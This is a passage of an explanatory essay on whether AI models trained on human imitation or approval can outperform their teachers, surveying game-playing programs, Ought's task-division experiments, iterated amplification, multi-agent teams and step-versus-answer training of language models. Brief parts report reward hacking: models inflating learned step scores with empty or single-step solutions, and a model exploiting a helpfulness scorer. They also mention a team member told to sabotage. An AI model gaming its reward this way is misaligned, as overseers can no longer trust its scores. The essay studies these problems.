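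In the chess experiment, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached ratings of about 1,500 at a temperature of 0.001. They outperformed the players they were trained on only when the temperature was low, as the theory predicts. Zhang and colleagues used the chess program Stockfish to find the source of the improvement. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points. The gain was small in most positions but more than 5 points in some. This pattern fits the idea that weak players usually play reasonably but sometimes make a serious blunder, and that different players blunder in different places.

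The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not exceed them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these players' choices were too similar. A player rated 1,000 may play like a 1,500 player who makes random mistakes, but the difference between a 1,500 player and a 2,000 player involves more than random mistakes. The players' moves did become less varied as the rating limit rose, though the researchers could measure this only in common positions, mainly in openings and endgames. All three models ended up near 1,500, so a simpler possible explanation is that a network of this size can do no better without seeing the board.

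Other chess programs show a similar pattern. Maia is a family of networks that imitate Lichess players at different levels. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) observe in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that at low temperature the weakest Maia networks seem to outperform the players they copy, but that the networks improve much less from level to level than the players do. The network that imitates players rated 1,900 to 1,999 is hundreds of points weaker than those players, except in very fast games, where people have little time to think ahead. Go networks trained on games by masters have likewise reached only a middling expert level. Averaging out blunders seems to help most when the players being copied are weak. Strong players depend more on calculation, which a network cannot easily reproduce without searching ahead.

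Later work looked for other ways for a model to outperform its teachers. When Abreu and colleagues asked a language model questions that needed facts from two different experts, it answered 34 percent correctly, compared with about 20 percent for a simple guessing rule. When it could write down the intermediate fact first, it answered more than 60 percent correctly. Writing out the steps helped the model much as search helped AlphaGo's policy network. But Abreu and colleagues say their framework leaves out "skill discovery". Zhang and colleagues likewise describe their chess result as removing errors, with no evidence of solutions that a human expert could not have devised.

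### Search that stays close to human play

A program can also search for good outcomes while paying a penalty for departing from human behavior. Jacob and colleagues tried this in several games. For Diplomacy, their method gives the program a reward of

expected result − λ D(π‖τ)

Here π is the program's policy, τ is a policy that imitates people, and D is the KL divergence used earlier for the block-stacking robot. The number λ sets the price of being unlike a person. For a single decision, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to

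τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ)

where Q(a) is the expected result of action a. With a very large λ the program simply imitates people, and as λ approaches zero it plays whatever it expects to work best.

The penalty rules out a move completely only if people never play it, but a large λ can make a good move very unlikely if people rarely play it. Suppose people play their favorite move half the time and another move once in 10,000 times. The program is equally likely to play either move when the rare one's expected result is better by λ ln(5,000), or about 8.5λ. If the program measures results as the chance of winning and λ is 0.01, the rare move needs an advantage of 8.5 percentage points. If λ is 0.1, it needs 85 points, so the program will hardly ever play it.

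In chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used the same kind of tree search as AlphaGo, which favors moves that a network trained on human games considers likely. They searched only 50 lines per move. With the Maia chess network for players rated 1,900 to 1,999, search raised the share of human moves predicted correctly from 53.2 to 54.3 percent. With a Go network trained on professional games, the share rose from 57.8 to 58.5 percent. Some search settings improved prediction and also won more than 90 percent of games against the same network without search.

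Up to a point, then, the programs became both stronger and more human-like. When the researchers further weakened the pull toward human moves, accuracy at predicting those moves fell to 52.4 percent in chess and 57.1 percent in Go, below that of the network alone. Accuracy probably rose at first because good players look ahead, so a program that also looks ahead imitates them better. Search helped most with predicting the strongest players. The researchers did not test these programs against people, so the results suggest a way to close the gap between a program and the players it imitates but do not show that the programs surpassed them.

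Unlike chess and Go, Diplomacy tests whether a program can cooperate with other players. Seven players compete for control of a map of Europe, and each usually needs help from some of the others. In the version that researchers use most, players cannot talk, so they must show their intentions through their moves. An earlier program called DORA, which learned by self-play without human data, was superhuman in a two-player version of the game. In the full game, it did very well among copies of itself but poorly among players who behaved like people. Starting self-play from a policy trained to imitate human players helped, but the program still drifted away from human conventions.

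Bakhtin and colleagues therefore kept the penalty in place throughout self-play when they trained their program, Diplodocus. They assumed that other players would mostly stay close to human habits, so they modeled those players with a range of values of λ, some of them high. They gave Diplodocus a low λ so that it could depart from human habits more freely. This let it predict what people would do and choose a good response.

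Two versions of the program competed in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, all anonymous. The two versions had the highest average scores of the 48 participants who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third by Elo rating. Staying close to human methods was part of playing well here because the other players were human. But the reward still came from the result of the game, and the program could still make unusual moves when they were good enough to outweigh the penalty.

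### What players learned from the programs

A ceiling set by human methods can rise because people learn new methods. During its training, AlphaGo Zero discovered several standard corner sequences that professionals had worked out over centuries. It later tended to choose variations nobody had known. Once such games are public, people can study them, and many players come to recognize moves that no competent player would have made before.

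In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a modern Go program to judge the quality of more than 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play improved markedly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made new moves more often, and those moves were better than earlier new moves. Professionals now train with such programs, so they presumably copied some of the new moves from them. Even so, a program trained to imitate games from 2021 would learn methods that one trained on games from 2015 could not.

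In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach AlphaZero's methods directly to human chess players. AlphaZero is a more general version of AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess. They searched its internal activity for patterns that corresponded to ideas about good play, and kept those that seemed to be missing from human games and that another network could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters tried to solve positions illustrating these ideas, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then tried new positions of the same kind. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often after studying.

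The study had only four players and no comparison group that practiced without AlphaZero's answers, but the result suggests that at least some superhuman chess depends on ideas a person can learn from examples. An overseer who had learned these ideas could approve moves they would previously have rejected, which would raise the ceiling on an agent trained on their approval. In both Go and chess, however, a program rewarded for winning had to find the ideas before anyone could learn them.

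## Experiments in dividing work among people and among models

Iterated amplification assumes that several workers who each handle a small part of a problem can outperform any one of them. Researchers can test this assumption directly, and have tried dividing work among people and, more recently, among language models. A useful experiment compares the group with its best member, because a group that beats only its average member has not exceeded what one person can do. It should also show whether each step stayed recognizable or one gifted member did the difficult work.

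### A relay of programmers

In late 2018, Ought ran a relay in which programmers tackled puzzles from Project Euler, a website of problems that need both mathematical insight and working code. One puzzle is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player worked for ten minutes and then left, and someone new continued from the shared notes and code. The relay ended when a player computed the right answer, which the website could confirm.

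Ought reports that 98 people signed up and made 281 attempts on 40 problems, spending about 47 hours. They solved four of the problems. In a later write-up, which gives the number of players as 103, the organizers estimated that one player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. They concluded that the relay was probably less efficient than a single person, but they never ran an experiment comparing the two.

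The 36 failures are weak evidence against dividing work, because most relays were short. The average problem got seven attempts, or 70 minutes, and 15 problems got fewer than five attempts. Some players could not have solved these puzzles alone, even with unlimited time.

The longest relay passed through 41 players, almost seven hours of work, and probably failed because of a mistake in one line of code. Nobody could understand both the problem and the program well enough in ten minutes to find it. One player remembered opening a ten-page document and spending the whole turn reading it. Players made the most progress when someone before them had left a self-contained next step. In one puzzle about prime numbers, for example, a newcomer could write a fast test for whether a number is prime without understanding the rest of the puzzle.

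The organizers drew almost no conclusions about the larger question because they could not tell whether the choice of problems, the players or the software had caused the failures.

Ought also had people divide questions into trees of subquestions, as in iterated amplification. In seven one-hour sessions, groups of seven to ten people worked mainly on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test, usually with 90 seconds for each piece. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few. Ought tentatively concluded that dividing work seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

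In both experiments the steps were small and easy to follow, and the groups were slower than a capable individual. But individuals could already solve these problems, so neither experiment tested whether a group could solve a problem that none of its members could solve alone.

### Judging expert work in pieces

In March 2019, Ought switched from having people produce answers in pieces to having them judge experts' answers in pieces. One reason, according to Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), was that checking is often easier than doing. Only the judge would have to work in small steps.

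In the first version, a judge had to decide what the author of a music review thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review. Two experts who had read all of it gave answers, one honest and the other plausible but wrong. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each question started the same contest again with a new judge, until a judge felt able to decide without asking any. The experts could mislead the judge in any way except by misquoting the review.

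Ought had not shown that this worked reliably. It had hoped that good ways of questioning would emerge as people played to win, but many of the strategies they tried suited only this game. In one review, 22 people worked through 42 subquestions over more than two months without producing an answer.

In a simpler experiment with clearer numerical results, Ought (2020) asked experts to read a film review by Roger Ebert and write a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false. Each expert supported the claim with subclaims and quotations, and a different expert added quotations that undermined each step. Judges who had not read the review then saw one step at a time. Some rated whether the quotations supported a subclaim, and others rated whether the subclaims, if true, supported the main claim. The system accepted a claim only if the combined ratings for every step were high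 enough.

About half of the 49 claims were true. When judges saw only the claim, the system was right 55 percent of the time, which is close to guessing. It was right 65 percent of the time with one layer of evidence and 69 percent with two. With two layers, it accepted 11 claims, of which 10 were true, but rejected 14 true ones. These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought chose how to combine the ratings after seeing them. Two other ways of combining the ratings gave accuracies of 59 and 55 percent with two layers. Judges also often disagreed widely about the same step.

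Some false claims went undetected because each of their subclaims looked reasonable. One was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see it spreading were correct, but the reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could answer only with quotations, and no quotation could show that a piece of evidence was missing.

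The experts who had read the whole review decided which claims were true, so the judges could at best match the experts. The experiment therefore tested whether people who see very little can supervise someone who has seen more, and the result was weakly positive.

### The evidence from real organizations

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, thought the relay's outcome was predictable. In 2022, in what he called an uncharitable rant, he argued that anyone who has worked in a sizable company knows that people are bad at dividing intellectual problems. He called HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy". HCH's defenders expect it to work better than real bureaucracies because all its members would be trying to help. Wentworth replied that most real bureaucrats are decent people trying to help, and that their organizations still work badly because coordination is hard.

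Wentworth gave the example of a business owner who needs a contract. The owner knows what the business wants, and a lawyer knows the law. He expects an owner who is also an expert in contracts to get a better result than an owner and a lawyer working together, even though people have had centuries and a strong financial incentive to make that collaboration work equally well.

He also described how a tree of well-meaning helpers could go wrong. Someone far down the tree ignores the question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive, each person passes it up, whether or not it is true. A larger tree produces more of these messages, so the ones that reach the top are the most persuasive of an enormous number.

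One reader answered that, among companies that had been through the startup program Y Combinator, sale value rose roughly in proportion to the number of employees, and nearly all those that sold for more than $100 million had over 100 employees. Wentworth countered that valuable companies can afford to hire, and that Instagram had about 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. He also pointed out that 100 people get more done in a month than one person. The question for iterated amplification is whether they still do when nobody handles a large part of the problem.

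Another reader guessed, based on experience with programming projects, that a team's speed grows with the square root of its size, so 100 people would create value ten times as fast as one. That is inefficient, but Christiano's assumption requires only that adding people brings some improvement. However, a faster team may still get stuck on the same problems as its best member.

A reader who had worked on many engineering teams said that ten people can design a better product than any of them could alone, but they have to explain things to one another constantly, until each understands much of what the others do. For example, the best solution to a problem with a laser may be a different algorithm, and someone who knows only about lasers will miss it. The reader expected that replacing the ten with 100 people who each spent a tenth of the time would wreck the project.

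Other replies concerned differences between people and copies of a model. Economic theory traces much of the waste in organizations to members' conflicting interests, which copies need not have. Wentworth had worked at startups of about 20 people who seemed to share a goal but still had trouble coordinating. He accepted that developers can work out an elaborate procedure once and give it to every copy, whereas an organization has to teach it to each employee, but he thought anyone relying on this advantage should test it on people first. He was more hopeful about copies organized as small teams that talk freely and can run experiments.

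Real organizations are good evidence that groups of people who understand much of the whole task can outperform individuals. They are much weaker evidence that this holds when each person sees only a fragment for a few minutes, although small fragments would make training data cheap and each step easy to inspect.

### Five small algorithms

In their 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues tested the complete amplification procedure on a small transformer that began with random answers. It had five tasks:

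- applying a permutation many times
- evaluating a variable defined through a chain of other variables
- adding up a function over all inputs that match a pattern
- finding the distance between two points in a network
- finding the label that belongs to a point's group

A permutation is a rule that sends each item in a set to an item in the same set, with no two items going to the same place. In the experiment there were up to 64 items, and the model had to say where an item ends up after up to 63 applications of the rule. Write σᵏ(x) for the place that item x reaches after k applications. The decomposition uses two facts:

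σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

For example, a rule on five items might send 1 to 4, 4 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 3, and 3 back to 1. To apply it 13 times to item 1, the human expert, H, first asks the model, X, where six applications take item 1. The answer is 4. H then asks where six applications take item 4, and the answer is 2. Finally, H looks up where the rule sends item 2 and gets the correct result, 5. X can answer the questions about six applications because it has already learned to do so in the same way from questions about three, which H can answer by looking up the rule three times. Four halvings reduce 63 applications to three.

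The shortest-path task was more like search. H asked X for the next point on the route, sometimes compared that point with a randomly chosen neighbor, and kept whichever was closer to the destination. This let X improve on its initially random guesses.

X learned all five tasks, at most modestly more slowly than a model trained directly on correct answers. Direct training needed tens of millions of labelled examples, while amplification called on H between 6,000 and 24,000 times per task (7,000 for the permutation task). X still needed a vast number of examples, but other models generated most of them after learning to imitate H's decompositions. This roughly doubled the computing needed for each question.

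The trained X could answer in one step questions that H could not answer without its help, and it learned to do so from recognizable steps. However, H was a short program that the researchers wrote for each task. They already knew that a rule can be applied 2k times by applying it k times and then k times again, so the experiment left out the hardest part, which is working out how to divide the problem. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show whether people can divide interesting real tasks.

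### Summaries of whole books

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes an early test on a realistic task. OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3, a language model that could read only about 1,500 words at a time, to summarize novels averaging more than 100,000 words. A fixed program cut each book into passages. The model summarized every passage, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary remained.

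Wu and colleagues started with models that had already learned to predict human text and trained them by behavior cloning on summaries that people had written. People then chose the better of two summaries, and the researchers used reinforcement learning to make the models produce summaries that people would prefer. Training rewarded each summary only for the approval it received, not for helping with a later one. People could judge a summary without having read the book, which made each judgment more than 50 times cheaper to collect.

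To test the result, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries, and rated the other summaries on a scale from 1 to 7. Over 5 percent of summaries by the best large model scored 6, and over 15 percent scored 5. Some human summaries got the same scores, but the model's summaries were much worse on average and often read like lists of events.

The largest models trained on people's preferences did significantly better than those trained only by behavior cloning. They also had more data, which could have explained the difference, so Wu and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on single passages. Reinforcement learning with 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons clearly outperformed behavior cloning with 20,000 demonstrations, and each comparison took people a third as long to make as a demonstration.

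Dividing the book also caused mistakes. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A chapter summary may also leave out an early detail in a detective story that becomes important only at the end, or the small signs of a growing resentment. A person could use the tree of summaries to trace a stated fact back to its source, but not to find a theme that every summary had left out.

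GPT-3 is long out of date, and models can now read a whole novel at once. But the experiment shows that approval can beat imitation when both are used on the same small pieces of a task, and that the combined result can still be worse than one attentive reader's.

### A million moves without an error

Recent models can carry out much longer tasks when the work is divided. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). Leading models that tried to write out the whole solution had usually failed with more than five or six disks.

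Meyerson and colleagues made a separate call to a model for every move. Each call gave the model the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position. They sampled answers for each move until one was three votes ahead of any other. They threw away answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because such answers were more likely to be wrong.

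Suppose one answer is correct with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case for voting. If the winner must lead by k votes, then over s independent steps

probability of no errors = [1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ

The best models got roughly one move in 1,000 wrong. Without voting, a model with that error rate would have essentially no chance of finishing the puzzle. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to about 35 percent, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9 percent. Even a model that is wrong one time in ten would succeed about 98 percent of the time with a lead of eight. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the method can work for such long tasks.

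The system made every move correctly. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that is not a reasoning model. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. In these tests, reasoning models were not reliable enough on single moves to justify their higher price.

This was a very large gain in length and reliability over the same model working alone, and a person could check every move. It was not a gain in insight, because the prompt contained the strategy and a programmer can solve the puzzle with a few lines of code. Meyerson and colleagues included the strategy deliberately, to test execution separately from coming up with ideas.

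As with the chess models, voting cannot correct a mistake that most of the votes share. One move took 18 rounds of voting, although it didn't look unusually difficult. Voting would do much worse on a step that needs a new idea, because almost every sample would lack the idea. Meyerson and colleagues have begun to let models propose how to divide a problem and vote on the proposals. They report promising results on multiplying large numbers, a task people already know how to divide.

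### Models that divide their own problems

In other systems, the model itself divides the work. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, put a long text into a programming environment instead of directly into the model. The main model starts with little more than the text's length and opening words. It writes code to search the text and cut it up, and the code can call a model on each piece and combine the answers. Here GPT-5 was the main model, and the smaller GPT-5 mini handled the pieces.

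Their results separate the effect of the programming environment from that of the extra calls:

| Task | GPT-5 alone | With the programming environment | With calls to GPT-5 mini as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a body of code | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| Questions that need facts from several of 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 |
| Classifying and counting entries in a long list | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 |
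| Finding pairs of entries that meet a condition | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 |

On the first two tasks, nearly all the improvement came from letting the model search the text with code. Many of these texts were too long for GPT-5 to read, so its low scores alone are weak evidence of how well it reasons. Calls to other models mattered more on the last two tasks, which require a judgment about almost every entry. GPT-5 could read the whole text in the pairs task and still failed almost completely. When the called models could call further models, up to three levels deep, the score on that task rose to 76.0.

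This goes further than the Towers of Hanoi experiment, because no person told the model how to divide each text. But the divisions were familiar ones that a competent programmer could have written, such as classifying every entry and then comparing the results. GPT-5 is also a reasoning model, trained partly by reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show that a model trained only to imitate people would divide the task as well.

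A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing imitation. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to copy 1,000 selected runs in which a much larger model had managed a divided task. Qwen3-8B's scores on the four tasks above rose by a median of 28 percent, even though the training runs were on unrelated subjects. A model can therefore learn something general about dividing work from imitating another model, at least if that model is stronger.

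Later systems build this division of work into how a model generates text. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), a model can open a fresh context for a subtask, solve it there, and return only the answer. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes this as a stack of contexts in which the running copy of the model reads only the top one. The whole computation can therefore be much longer than any single context. Like Ought's judges, the copy that receives an answer cannot see the reasoning behind it.

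### Teams of models

Models can also work as a team, exchanging messages as people do. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) compared such teams with their best members. Four models discussed a question for four rounds and then voted. On tests of knowledge, science and mathematics, the teams scored 6.3 to 41.1 percent below their best member. Telling them which member was the expert didn't solve the problem, although human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is. The models tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, and larger teams did worse.

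The one advantage of this habit was that a member told to sabotage the team did little damage. The teams did not divide the work, since all four members discussed the same question and nobody directed them as H does in iterated amplification. The result is therefore more a reason for caution about committees than about divided work.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested division more broadly, comparing single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, all with the same tools and computing budget. On financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8 percent higher than a single agent. On a planning game in which each move depends on earlier ones, every kind of team scored 39 to 70 percent lower than a single agent.

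Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt once a single agent could solve more than about 45 percent of a task. This matters for iterated amplification, which needs several copies of a model to keep outperforming one copy as the model improves. However, they held total computation fixed, so the more a team used on messages, the less it had left for the task. Their results show where dividing work is inefficient, but not that it cannot help.

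Coordination also takes more resources as teams grow. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams of agents built web applications, and computing per agent was lowest with about eight agents. In larger teams, both computing per agent and total computing rose. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that the benefits of teams depend heavily on the task and on how the agents coordinate.

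Checking may matter as much as the number of agents. Kim and colleagues estimate that agents amplified errors 17.2 times when they worked independently and 4.4 times when a coordinator checked their work before combining it. A coordinator that is a language model can miss mistakes, whereas the teams of agents that formalized large mathematical proofs in 2026 had a program to check every step. None of the team experiments here resembles Yudkowsky's challenge, in which workers who each have one day must invent a method that none of them knows. The experiments measure performance on tasks whose answers or requirements people had already set, so even the largest gains are clearer evidence of better use of existing methods than of the discovery of new ones.

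## Experiments in training language models on steps or on results

Dividing up a task uses the abilities a model already has, whereas training can change them. Mathematics problems are convenient for comparing training that rewards steps with training that rewards results, because a program can check the final answer and a person can read the working line by line.

### Marking the working or the answer

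In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems. Some versions learned by behavior cloning from about 7,000 human-written worked solutions. Others were given only five worked examples, then trained on their own attempts that reached the right answer.

In testing, each version made 96 attempts at every problem. The researchers took either the most common answer or one chosen using scores from a second model. They trained some of these scoring models on whether final answers were right and others on people's judgments of each step. Human raters then checked solutions with correct final answers for mistakes in the working.

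| What the model learned from | How the answer was chosen | Wrong answers | Right answers with faulty working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own successful attempts | Most common | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Most common | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Its own successful attempts | Scorer trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Scorer trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Scorer trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |
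| Human solutions, then approval of each step | Scorer trained on steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The model trained on answers was almost as accurate as the one trained on steps and needed far fewer human labels, but it more often reached the right number through bad reasoning. The raters frequently disagreed about what counted as a mistake, so small differences in the last column mean little.

The bottom row is an early case of approval with a one-step horizon. At each step the model proposed 96 continuations, the scorer picked the one it rated most likely correct, and the model trained on those picks. The trained model made slightly fewer errors than one that only copied people and used the same scorer. Another version trained on whole solutions, picked by a scorer that had learned from final answers, and did about equally well. It had 12.7 percent wrong answers and 3.4 percent faulty working.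 But most adults would recognize every good step in a grade-school problem, so this experiment could hardly have revealed a ceiling on approval.

Surprisingly, the ratings from scorers trained on final answers agreed more closely with people's judgments of the steps than with whether the answer was right. Sound working is presumably the best clue to a right answer, so a scorer trained to predict whether an answer is right learns to detect sound working. Uesato and colleagues caution that this may not hold for other kinds of problem.

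On harder problems, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a clear advantage for step feedback. The study used MATH, a collection of competition problems, and had people label 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions by a version of GPT-4. The scorer learned to estimate the probability that each step was correct, and a solution's score was these probabilities multiplied together. A solution with ten steps, each 99 percent likely to be correct, scores about 0.90. If one step drops to 20 percent, the score falls to about 0.18.

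The scorer trained on step labels picked a right answer for 78.2 percent of the test problems, choosing among as many as 1,860 attempts at each. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it got 72.9 percent right, compared with 63.8 percent for a scorer trained on final answers and 61.3 percent for a majority vote. The two scorers had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also trained smaller scorers on identical solutions, using the large scorer in place of human labelers. Training on step labels still gave much better results. When a solution is wrong, a label on the final answer shows only that there is a mistake somewhere, while step labels also show where it is.

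However, the model that wrote the solutions did not learn from this feedback. Lightman and colleagues tested how well a scorer chooses among a fixed model's attempts, as in best-of-n sampling, so the chosen solution could be no better than the best one the model had already produced.

Human step labels are expensive, so later researchers looked for substitutes. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a 2023 method, Math-Shepherd, that rates a step by continuing the solution from there many times and checking how often it reaches the right answer. Every step gets a score, but the score depends on results, so a step can earn a high rating without anyone understanding why it works. Farquhar and colleagues rule out such feedback in their own method. *LeanPRM* instead takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a scorer that reads proofs in ordinary language. This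 rewards steps for being checkable, whether or not a person would have thought of them.

A learned scorer is also easier to fool than a check on the final answer. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) reports that models can raise their step scores by adding wordy steps that achieve nothing. In one experiment in *Stop Summation* (2025), a model learned to write its whole solution as one step, which defeated the purpose of scoring steps. In another, the scorer gave high marks to meaningless text. Adding a reward for correct final answers helped, though training still collapsed in a run that doubled the weight of the step rewards.

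### Rewarding only the answer

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero without giving it feedback on individual steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training, which started from a base model that had only learned to predict text. R1-Zero got no worked solutions to copy. It made 16 attempts at each question and earned a reward for each right answer and another for separating its reasoning from its answer.

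The size of each adjustment depended on how an attempt compared with the other 15:

adjustment = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Leaving the formatting reward aside, suppose one attempt in 16 is right. The formula gives that attempt +3.9 and each wrong one about −0.26, so training strongly reinforces a rare success. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

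Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, well above the average human competitor. Taking the majority answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7 percent. DeepSeek-V3, an assistant the company had built from the same base model without this training, scored 39.2 percent. On the hardest MATH problems, R1-Zero improved from about 55 to 90 percent.

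The model also began to write longer solutions, check its steps and try alternatives, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. DeepSeek had not directly rewarded these habits, and nobody had demonstrated them during this stage of training, but they resemble how people check their work and start again when they are stuck.

*DeepSeek-R1* gives two main reasons for withholding human solutions. The first is that people often leave out the checking and second thoughts that a model needs, so a model that copies their solutions doesn't practice these steps. This is close to Christiano's point that a learner may need a slower method than its teacher demonstrates. The paper's second reason is that copying people puts a ceiling on the model by ruling out "superior, non-human-like reasoning pathways".

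Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started from nothing, R1-Zero started from a base model trained on a vast amount of human mathematics and code, along with some AI-written answers from the web. DeepSeek says this training supplied the plausible attempts from which reinforcement learning could select. The company's early trials with much smaller base models produced no meaningful gains on AIME. R1-Zero's result therefore fits Patel's view that imitation is a good starting point for outcome search, and is weaker evidence that a model can do without imitation.

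DeepSeek had also tried scoring steps but gave it up. Its researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to tell whether a step was correct. Automatic labels were not good enough, and people could not label enough steps by hand. The researchers also expected the model to exploit any learned scorer. They saw something like this when they used a learned scorer to reward helpfulness. The scores kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests. They found step scorers useful for choosing among finished attempts, which is how Lightman and colleagues had used theirs.

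AlphaGo's kind of tree search did not work well in DeepSeek's training either. A language model has far more possible continuations at each point than a Go player has moves, and DeepSeek could not train a model to score unfinished solutions reliably enough. This is some evidence against assuming that results from games carry over to language models.

### What readable reasoning costs

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To build the more readable R1, DeepSeek took several thousand of R1-Zero's correct solutions, had people and a language model rewrite them in a natural, conversational style, and trained the base model to copy them. This model scored 59.0 percent on AIME, well below R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the lower score to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 74.0 percent, and the finished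 R1 reached 79.8 percent.

Starting from readable examples did not lower the finished model's score on AIME, but R1 did worse than R1-Zero on other tests. It scored 78.8 percent on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, compared with 88.1 for R1-Zero, and 71.5 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 75.8. R1 also went through a good deal of training for writing and general helpfulness, so these lower scores may have nothing to do with readability.

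DeepSeek measured more directly how keeping the reasoning in one language affects performance. It trained a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, using an added reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. The reward kept the reasoning in one language, while the model trained without it mixed languages more and more as training went on. Mathematics scores were about the same with the reward, and coding scores were slightly lower.

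That is a small loss, but the only gain is consistent language. Reasoning written entirely in English can still be impossible to follow. When DeepSeek later collected R1's solutions as training examples, it also had to throw out those with very long paragraphs or blocks of code in the reasoning, because the output was sometimes "chaotic and difficult to read". Readable reasoning can also be wrong. Uesato and colleagues' raters found mistakes in the reasoning behind many of the correct answers they examined.

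### New abilities or more reliable ones

R1-Zero's gains could mean that it learned new methods, or that it now used methods from its base model more reliably. Researchers try to tell these apart with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and researchers average this over many problems.

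Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2 percent of attempts. After training, it solves one in 80 percent of attempts and never solves the other. Its average pass@1 has risen from 2 to 40 percent, but its average pass@256 has fallen from 99.4 to 50 percent. The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, even though it can solve fewer problems.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the type of training used for R1-Zero. The trained models beat their base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion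 parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts steadily fell.

A model that makes hundreds of attempts at a mathematics problem may reach the right answer by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the models' working on the hardest problems they had solved. Of the 25 hardest in a set of grade-school problems, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 and the trained model to 23. The pattern also appeared in programming, where a program that passes every test is very unlikely to be a lucky guess.

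A base model could solve nearly all the problems that its trained version could. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, though Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems. They conclude that the base model sets an upper bound on current RLVR. If so, outcome reward brings the model closer to the ceiling that comes from imitating human text but does not remove it. Best-of-n sampling also brings a model closer to that ceiling, but it needs many attempts each time.

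Copying a stronger model did raise the limit. A small model trained on R1's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a similar contrast for a 32-billion-parameter base model, which scored 47.0 percent on AIME after extensive reinforcement learning and 72.6 percent when trained to copy R1 instead. In both cases, imitation helped the small model more than reinforcement learning on outcomes did. But R1 had gained much of its own skill from outcome reward, so this method still depends on some model having first learned through search.

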